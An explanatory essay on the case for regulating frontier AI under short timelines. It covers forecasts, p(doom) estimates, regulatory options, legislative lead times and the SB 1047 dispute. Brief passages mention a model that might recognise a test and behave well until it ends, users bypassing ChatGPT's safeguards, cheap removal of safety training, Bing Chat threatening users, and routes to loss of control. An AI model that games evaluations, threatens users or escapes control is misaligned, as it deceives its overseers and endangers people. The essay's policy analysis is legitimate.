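# Regulating frontier AI now: the argument from short timelines and the split it causes among AI safety advocates

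## What the dispute is about and where forecasts stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and companies have argued over whether governments should regulate those companies now or wait until they know more about the danger. Those who favor acting now argue that systems able to cause a catastrophe may arrive within a few years, and that a legislature that starts only when the danger is plain may finish too late. Others expect such systems much later, or doubt that they would end in disaster. They think early rules would be expensive and likely to miss their target, and that a false alarm could damage the credibility of the people who raised it.

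Much of this argument takes place inside the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, forum writers, funders, advocates and company staff who worry about catastrophic risk from AI but have no agreed doctrine. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 specialists because many of the field's opinions had been shared only in conversation. Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* reported on one part of the network, in Berkeley, California, around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People there work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match human values. Kaste also noted that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier companies that any rule would bind, had signed a public statement acknowledging a risk of extinction from AI.

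### Arrival and outcome

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A range of probabilities expresses it better than a single year, which hides how unsure the forecaster is. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the probability that person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People often run the two together, as though anyone who expects powerful AI soon must also expect the worst. All four combinations are coherent:

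| | Low p(doom) | High p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | Powerful AI comes within a few years, and its makers can find and fix its faults as they go | Powerful AI comes within a few years, before anyone knows how to control it |
| Long timeline | Powerful AI is decades away, and researchers will use the time to make it safe | Powerful AI is decades away, but controlling it is so hard that the extra time may not be enough |

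Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by a given year combines an estimate of when powerful AI will arrive with an estimate of how dangerous it will be. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the risk equals the chance that powerful AI arrives by that year multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it causes catastrophe by then. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive within ten years and gives it a 10% chance of causing catastrophe in that time would put the ten-year risk at 10%. So would someone who gives arrival a 20% chance and catastrophe a 50% chance if it arrives. Despite reporting the same risk, they would disagree about how soon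 a rule must be in force and how much it would have to prevent.

### How fast AI is advancing

The evidence that changed forecasts most in late 2026 concerns AI's role in its own development. An AI system that speeds up AI research helps build a better successor, which can speed up the research further, a loop usually called recursive self-improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies.

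The most direct measurement of the loop so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team interviewed roughly 15 employees and spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

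The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Many of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

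METR's figure measures speed, not danger or the date of any milestone. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

### When powerful AI might arrive

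Within a week the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had used this speed to forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI assistance alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. (The figure fits METR's two numbers, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.) The group forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had used a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading company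 would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding.

The November dates come from several methods. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, puts an SAR in July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that company staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. They name METR's assessment as their biggest single source, so a true acceleration nearer 1.4 would remove much of their reason for moving the dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but objected to treating full superintelligence,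 meaning AI that can do approximately everything better than people can, as the baseline for 2027.

A broader panel gave much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute polled AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction. Its milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two tests:

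- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists then forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
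|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by majority agreement | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | AGI comes before 2100 (80% likely) |
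| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, by majority agreement | Median 2047 | AGI comes before 2100 (80% likely) |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different events, so the 23 years between them don't measure how far the two groups disagree. An SAR only has to do AI research, and it can exist inside a single company without outsiders knowing. The panel's AGI must be on sale, fairly cheap and good at every desk job, and most of the panel must recognise it. The panel's median of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that gives a typical expert an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median some years after 2050. The panel also answered six months before METR published its assessment.

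Different definitions explain only part of the gap, because the forecasters also disagree about the pace of progress. TED-AI demands more ability than the panel's AGI, but the AI Futures Project gives it at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the typical expert gives the lesser ability about a 20% chance by 2039. One result in the panel's own survey suggests that its members tend to underestimate the pace. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were that the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

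Such results will not persuade everyone with a long timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that a person can expect both rapid gains on benchmarks and a long wait, if benchmarks are a poor guide to the abilities that matter. Epoch calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. A median also does not show how uncertain the forecasts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, attributed about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

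The most important date for a legislator may be the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, because a rule has to work before then. These medians don't estimate that date. Mowshowitz separates the arrival of a capability from later events that people also mean when they talk about timelines, including the point of no return, a visible AI takeover, and the death of everyone. He considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity could pass the point of no return during 2027.

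### How likely a catastrophe is

Estimates of p(doom) vary even more widely than timelines. The usual reference point is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison. Asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The gap implies that a minority gave very high answers. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, says in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar medians, with one at 10%. The choice of respondents affected the results far more than the wording did, as people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of around 50% before it began.

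Individual researchers' estimates of the risk that AI kills everyone reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views, and that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, publicly backed its warning. Hubinger put the risk at above 10% within a decade. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Older estimates fall in between. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites 20% from the computer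 scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023 and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Recent published estimates run from 5% to 70%, but they are not directly comparable. Amodei spoke of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, which need not mean extinction. Williams's figure depends on what governments do, so someone who shares it now could give a much lower one after a strict law passed. Retellings can also change a forecast's time limit. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shortens the period by more than half.

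Shendruk mainly objects that no data support such figures, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likewise treats p(doom) as a made-up number. They are right that nobody can calculate it from past cases, since there are none. A p(doom) is a judgement, useful for showing how seriously someone takes the danger and what they might accept to reduce it. Asking more respondents does not make it a measurement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) extends the researchers' question to 241 language models, but those models learned from human writing, so their answers add only weak evidence to what that writing already provides.

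### What "regulation" can mean

People who call for regulation may have any of six measures in mind. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- A transparency rule makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It does not let the state block a model.
- Mandatory testing obliges developers to submit a model to outside evaluators, and the government may stop its release.
- Licensing forbids a company to train or release a frontier model without a permit, which the state can refuse or withdraw.
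- Pacing deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Companies can also do this by agreement.
- A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable models, such as the six months that an open letter requested in 2023.
- A ban prohibits building superintelligence and has no fixed end.

The order is approximate, since a lenient licence can be less restrictive than a demanding test. Legislators can also write a trigger-based rule, whose stricter duties start only when someone observes a specified capability or event.

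Each measure needs a definition of the models it covers, which is difficult to write. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, distinguished models at the cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A fixed level would, over time, cover systems far behind the state of the art. A threshold based on computing power is easy to measure, but it gives developers a reason to manipulate how they count their computing. Toner and Fist judged only the mildest measures ready for use, such as a registry through which companies report on their models to the government. They considered mandatory assessments premature because there was no agreement on which tests to run, and they thought agencies lacked the capacity for licensing.

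The loudest demands of late 2026 are for measures at the other end of the list. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, or at least substantial pacing. Christiano, as Mowshowitz reports, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Opinion surveys can blur these differences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping" frontier development, a phrase that covers pacing, a pause and a ban. The distinction matters to the public, since Americans in a poll reported by CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. If a politician promised to "regulate now", a reporting duty could satisfy some of these people, while others would accept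 only a halt.

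## Why short timelines argue for acting before the evidence is in

Legislators often regulate a product only after it has hurt people. Those with short AI timelines think that this habit could be disastrous for frontier AI. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A binding rule usually takes a year or more to get from a first proposal to the day it applies.
2. AI that could cause a catastrophe may arrive sooner than that.
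3. Clear evidence of the danger may appear only shortly before the catastrophe, or not until it has begun.
4. Legislators who want a rule in force in time must therefore start before the evidence is clear.

The argument doesn't require certainty about dates. If dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving within three years, a law that takes three years to put in place has a 20% chance of being late. But the conclusion also depends on the rule lowering the risk, and on an unnecessary rule doing less harm than the lack of a necessary one. The four steps don't establish either of these.

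Some advocates also give a political reason to act quickly. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post by the head of a think tank, says that catastrophe is plausibly "only a few years" away and that Anthropic's Fable 5 model has opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers. If that attention fades, a law begun later may take longer to pass or may fail. The author acknowledges having an interest, since the think tank does this kind of work.

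### How long a law takes

Lead time is the time from the start of work on a rule to the day it first binds anyone. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all cover frontier AI and provide a rough measure of it. The count below starts with each law's first formal proposal, because the date private drafting began is rarely public.

| | EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
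|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 21 April 2021 | 7 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 |
| Adoption | 21 May 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| First binding duty | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First enforcement power | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Proposal to first duty | 4 years 3 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| Proposal to enforcement | 5 years 3 months | 12 months | 22 months |

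In Europe, the process began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). Parliament voted for the act in March 2024, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval that May, according to the law firm Sidley's *One Step Closer* (2024). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the first bans, on particular uses of AI, applied from February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI, followed in August. The EU's AI Office had no power to enforce those duties for another year, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply.

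ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission made its proposal, and it was more than three and a half years old when the AI Office gained its powers. Legislators used some of that time to improve the law, however. The 2021 text sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. The duties for general-purpose models were added during the negotiations, so a faster act might have missed frontier AI.

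Lead time can also grow after a law is adopted. The EU has moved its rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The rules for AI inside regulated products will apply only from August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, without which companies could not tell how to show compliance. These rules cover uses of AI rather than frontier models themselves, but mandatory testing of frontier models could be delayed for the same reason, since someone has to decide what the tests are.

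California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The state's attorney general enforces the law's civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) notes.

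The 12-month figure depends heavily on the starting date. MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, written in March 2025, describes SB 53 as a placeholder that left out safety reporting. Wiener added those duties in July, after a state working group had published its recommendations, and they became binding less than six months later. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* instead starts in February 2024 with SB 1047, Wiener's more sweeping bill, which Newsom vetoed. Counting from then makes the lead time about 23 months. The longer count is fairer for a legislature that starts from nothing, because SB 53 reused ideas and alliances from the failed bill.

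The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) lists New York's bill under Assemblymember Alex Bores's name. The bill became law in December 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), but Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign the final version until 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. Six weeks before that date, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

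These counts probably understate how long a strong rule would take. They cover only bills that became law, so they leave out SB 1047, which was vetoed. In addition, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are transparency rules, which a state can apply without the expert agency or agreed tests that stronger measures need.

### What delay costs on different timelines

Suppose that a law takes three years to come into force and that dangerous AI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. If someone's median forecast is *m* years away, the probability that the AI has still not arrived after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/*m*). A law begun today would come into force after three years, and one begun two years from now would do so after five.

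| Median time to arrival | Chance of arrival each year | Law begun today is in force in time | Law begun in two years is in force in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 2 years | 29% | 35% | 18% |
| 5 years | 13% | 66% | 50% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 90% | 84% |

Someone whose median timeline is two years would estimate that a two-year delay halves the law's chance of being in time, while someone whose median is 20 years would estimate a drop of only about one-fifteenth. They could agree about how dangerous AI is and what the law should contain, yet still disagree about whether to spend two more years studying the problem.

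The same figures make ordinary legislation unattractive to people with very short timelines. If the median is two years, even a law begun today will probably be late. If the median is one year, the law's chance of arriving in time is already so low that delay reduces it by only about nine percentage points. Under these assumptions, the reduction in percentage points is largest when the median is about 2.7 years. People who expect dangerous AI much sooner than that have less reason to hurry a three-year law and more reason to look for a faster measure.

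If the median timeline is two years, a measure that takes six months has an 84% chance of being in time, compared with 35% for the law that takes three years. If the median is 20 years, choosing the faster measure raises the chance only from 90% to 98%. Short timelines therefore favour executive action, which needs no vote in a legislature, and commitments by the companies, which need no government involvement.

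Measures that can be adopted quickly are also easier to undo. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports from frontier developers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The following month, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this might permanently stall a proposed federal rule on reporting models and computing power. Company commitments are weaker still, because a company can usually rewrite its own. According to the legislative findings in New York's amended RAISE Act, major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. The act therefore lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

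The assumption of a constant yearly chance is unrealistic, especially for anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research. If the yearly chance rises over time while the medians stay the same, the contrast grows, because someone with a 20-year median loses even less by waiting two years, while today's law is even more likely to be late for someone with a two-year median.

Current forecasts are further apart than the two-year and 20-year examples. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI implies a median of little more than a year. With that median, the formula gives a law that takes three years to come into force about a 15% chance of doing so before TED-AI arrives. With the Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert forecast for AGI, the same law has a 95% chance of being in force before AGI arrives. Neither milestone is itself a catastrophe, so a law that came into force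 a little after the milestone could still be useful.

### Whether a warning would come early enough

The calculation assumes that legislators choose when to start. In practice, many would wait for clear evidence of danger, and the date of that evidence then matters more than anyone's median forecast. Waiting works only if the warning interval, the time between the first clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself, is longer than the lead time.

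The length of the warning is separate from how far off the danger is. Suppose again that a law takes three years. If a catastrophe is 20 years away and the first clear evidence appears one year before it, legislators who wait for that evidence finish two years too late. If the catastrophe is five years away but clear evidence appears next year, they finish with a year to spare. People with long timelines can therefore defend waiting for proof only if they also expect a long enough warning.

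A long timeline gives legislators more time to start regulating without proof. If they knew that the catastrophe was exactly 20 years away, they could start in year 17 with or without evidence. But nobody knows the date, so the usual plan is to wait for evidence before starting. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes how this kind of uncertainty tempts governments to delay, but argues that delay has its own risks.

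The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives several reasons to expect little warning. People discover some abilities only after release. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, despite extensive testing. Buyers can also change a model after its developer has tested it, and researchers have stripped safety training from language models for as little as $200. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. These examples show that tests can miss things, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophic abilities, because the faults were mostly embarrassing and companies could often repair them.

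The most important signs may also appear inside a company first, but the warning interval for legislators starts only when they learn of the evidence. For its redacted assessment of Anthropic, for example, METR saw internal data that no legislature had.

Faster progress also shortens the interval between a warning and the danger it signals. Suppose one ability gives clear warning of another, more dangerous one, which would take two more years to develop at the old pace. If progress doubles in speed, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic on well-defined tasks, the dangerous ability arrives after one year, but the legislature still needs as much time to act.

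The warning interval could still be long. Weaker systems may cause smaller accidents of the same kind before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe, and legislators might move faster after a visible accident than they did on SB 53. Governments can also lengthen the interval by requiring testing and reporting, which would let them see evidence sooner. They can shorten the time they need to respond by drafting a law in advance, so that they only have to activate it once the warning comes.

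### The Collingridge dilemma

The tension between acting too early and too late is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge argued that society can change a technology most easily while it is young, but cannot yet foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma.

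One of Collingridge's examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The authorities could deal with dust because it was visible, but nobody could yet predict the larger social effects of mass car ownership confidently enough to regulate them. By the time those effects were plain, people had arranged their towns, jobs and habits around driving.

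If Collingridge is right, a law becomes harder to pass and enforce with each year of growth, as more businesses depend on the technology and more money is invested in it. The worked example leaves this out, because it treats a law as equally useful whenever it comes into force, provided that happens before dangerous AI arrives. Some steps in AI are even harder to undo. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, which the Centre for Future Generations cites as an unintended release, nobody could recall the copies.

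Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well enough to justify regulating early on a best guess. He instead recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and deliberately searching for signs that they were wrong. For frontier AI, this favours rules that a legislature can revise or repeal, and it counts against releasing systems that nobody can withdraw. It gives less support to a ban with no fixed end, and no support to waiting for evidence without looking for it.

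### Missing evidence as a reason to regulate

Casper and colleagues dispute the assumption that good evidence will accumulate while governments wait. They were answering calls for "evidence-based AI policy". Newsom, when he vetoed SB 1047, said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new regime until researchers understood the additional risk from AI compared with existing computer systems. In an article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to demanding it before passing the rules that would produce it.

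They identify six biases in the evidence that already exists:

- **Selective disclosure.** Developers choose what to reveal. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft corrected the fault without publishing a report on it.
- **Ease of measurement.** Researchers learn most about what they can easily test. Training can stop a model from making openly hostile statements about a group while subtler prejudices remain. Many benchmarks intended to measure harmlessness mostly reflect a model's general ability.
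- **Precedent.** A clean record says little about a new kind of failure. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it was lost on the tenth, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.
- **Narrow membership.** AI researchers come from a small range of countries and social groups, so they may neglect harms elsewhere, such as those involving caste in India.
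- **Professional values.** An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they stressed the performance of systems far more than users' rights or ethical principles.
- **Industry involvement.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each ranked among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference, and most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

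Disclosure and precedent matter most for catastrophic risk, because companies hold much of the relevant evidence and there has been no earlier frontier AI catastrophe to learn from. Narrow membership better explains why researchers overlook everyday harms. All six give reasons to think the record is incomplete, but they can't show how large the risk is, since an unpublished incident report might describe a serious danger or a trivial fault.

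Casper and colleagues also note that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests called for more research to delay regulation, and they set quotations from those campaigns beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 to show how similar they sound. They add that five of the 17 researchers behind the Bommasani article had industry ties that the article did not disclose. These are good reasons to examine the motives of people who ask for delay, but someone with a financial interest can still be right that the evidence is thin.

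The positive argument depends on a distinction between substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they also argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules that produce information.

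They propose 15 aims for such rules. Developers would register frontier models, assess the risks, have outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. Governments would set up expert institutes and protect whistleblowers. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would discourage empty paperwork. By the paper's count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully achieved nine of the aims and partly achieved five, while the United States had achieved one. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey surveys these laws in the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

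The argument for acting early is strong for disclosure rules. A reporting duty is useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, because the reports can reassure people as well as alarm them. Mistakes also do fairly little harm. If a threshold based on computing power catches the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork. Critics answer that the paperwork is a burden and that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to take many of these steps, and that if stricter rules follow, it will be because policymakers found the new information persuasive. They also note that lawyers often advise companies not to write dangers down, since an opponent could use the document in court. Some of the evidence might therefore never exist without a legal duty to keep records.

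Given what the paper concedes, the argument does not justify binding limits. A limit on training or release produces little information by itself, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms depends on the missing facts. If the danger is imaginary, a reporting rule wastes some staff time, while a halt to training could lose years of medical and economic benefits.

Mandatory testing can include both a duty to let outsiders test a model and a power to stop its release. Ignorance about the model's risks supports the duty, because testing produces evidence. The power to stop release needs a further justification. A short hold during testing is the easiest restriction to justify by the need for evidence, because without it the results might arrive after the model has spread. The same reasoning would not support keeping the model off the market once the tests had found nothing.

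Supporters of stronger limits therefore have to show more than that evidence is missing. They have to show that the harm would be irreversible, that any warning would probably leave too little time to put limits in place, and that the risk is high enough to justify a limit that may prove unnecessary. The Centre for Future Generations relies on the first two points when it asks governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop at all. AEI draws the opposite conclusion from the speed of AI, and recommends starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both inferences can be sound, since fast progress can make a law arrive too late or become obsolete.

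Gathering evidence first has a serious drawback for people with short timelines because the delays add up. If a reporting law takes one year, its reports take another year to reveal a clear danger, and a binding limit then takes three more, the limit arrives after five years. In the worked example, the probability that it arrives in time is 84% with a 20-year median and 18% with a two-year median. One year may also be optimistic for the reports, since New York's new office does not have to publish its first annual review until 2028. Legislators could shorten the sequence by writing the limit now and having it take effect only when the reports show a danger specified in the law.

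## The case for waiting, tested against what happened

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger predecessor of SB 53, on 29 September 2024. The dispute over the bill produced a detailed argument for waiting, which can be checked against what has happened since.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the means to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill text quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan and, as The Hill reports, test the model before releasing it.

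SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance each year. Companies would have been legally liable for harm, according to Michigan Public (2024), but no official would have had to approve a model before release. The bill was therefore stronger than a transparency rule but weaker than mandatory testing.

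The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed it. Among the frontier companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although Anthropic's chief executive preferred rules centred on transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, publicly criticised his former employer's opposition.

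The best-known researchers who opposed the bill, such as Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, came from outside the AI safety community. Within that community, supporting the bill became almost a condition of membership. The law professor Kevin Frazier called the bill "a litmus test" on the Lawfare podcast.

Legislators were less divided, passing the bill by 32 to 1 in the state Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Events in cybersecurity have so far gone against his first objection, because the ability that alarmed governments appeared first in one of the most capable general-purpose models. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024) notes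 that Newsom also promised to work with outside experts on better-informed rules. SB 53 followed from that work.

### Ball's three conditions

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought SB 1047 was premature. He explained why in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

Ball wanted legislators to wait until someone had shown more clearly that AI models could cause a catastrophe, and said he would not necessarily be shocked if that happened soon. A later bill could then address the dangers that had appeared. Ball thought the federal government was better suited to the task than California, and such evidence would also push it to act. He expected many promising technologies in the coming decade and did not want to set a precedent of regulating each one on speculation. AI research had stalled after earlier booms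 and might stall again. Most supporters of the bill agreed that existing models were not dangerous, and the bill would have covered none of the models then available to the public.

Supporters replied that proof would come too late. Ball answered that this worry makes sense only to someone who believes three things at once:

1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe of the size described in SB 1047.
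2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap most believable. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size and value than on the attacker's skill, so a model that became even moderately useful to attackers might do great harm. He saw four possible routes to the loss of control, any one of which would be enough, but he thought them all unlikely. Two involve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

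| How a dangerous model could end up uncontrolled | Why Ball doubted it |
|---|---|
| The most capable model is open-weight from the start | Closed companies led the field, and releasing such a model would take billions of dollars and extreme recklessness |
| A closed company controls its own model badly | Companies can watch how customers use a model and cut off those who abuse it |
| An open-weight developer catches up and releases a dangerous model anyway | Meta and Mistral had investors and public scrutiny to worry about, and Meta tested its models seriously |
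| A hostile group or state builds one | Most groups lack the resources, a state might not want such a model to exist, and a California law would not stop either |

Ball cited the pandemic, when officials took control of much of daily life within weeks, as evidence that government can act quickly. He noted that the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, might let the government seize a frontier company's computers. He concluded that rejecting SB 1047 was unlikely to leave policymakers without time to act. He acknowledged that a short timeline might require a new kind of policy, but left that "for another day".

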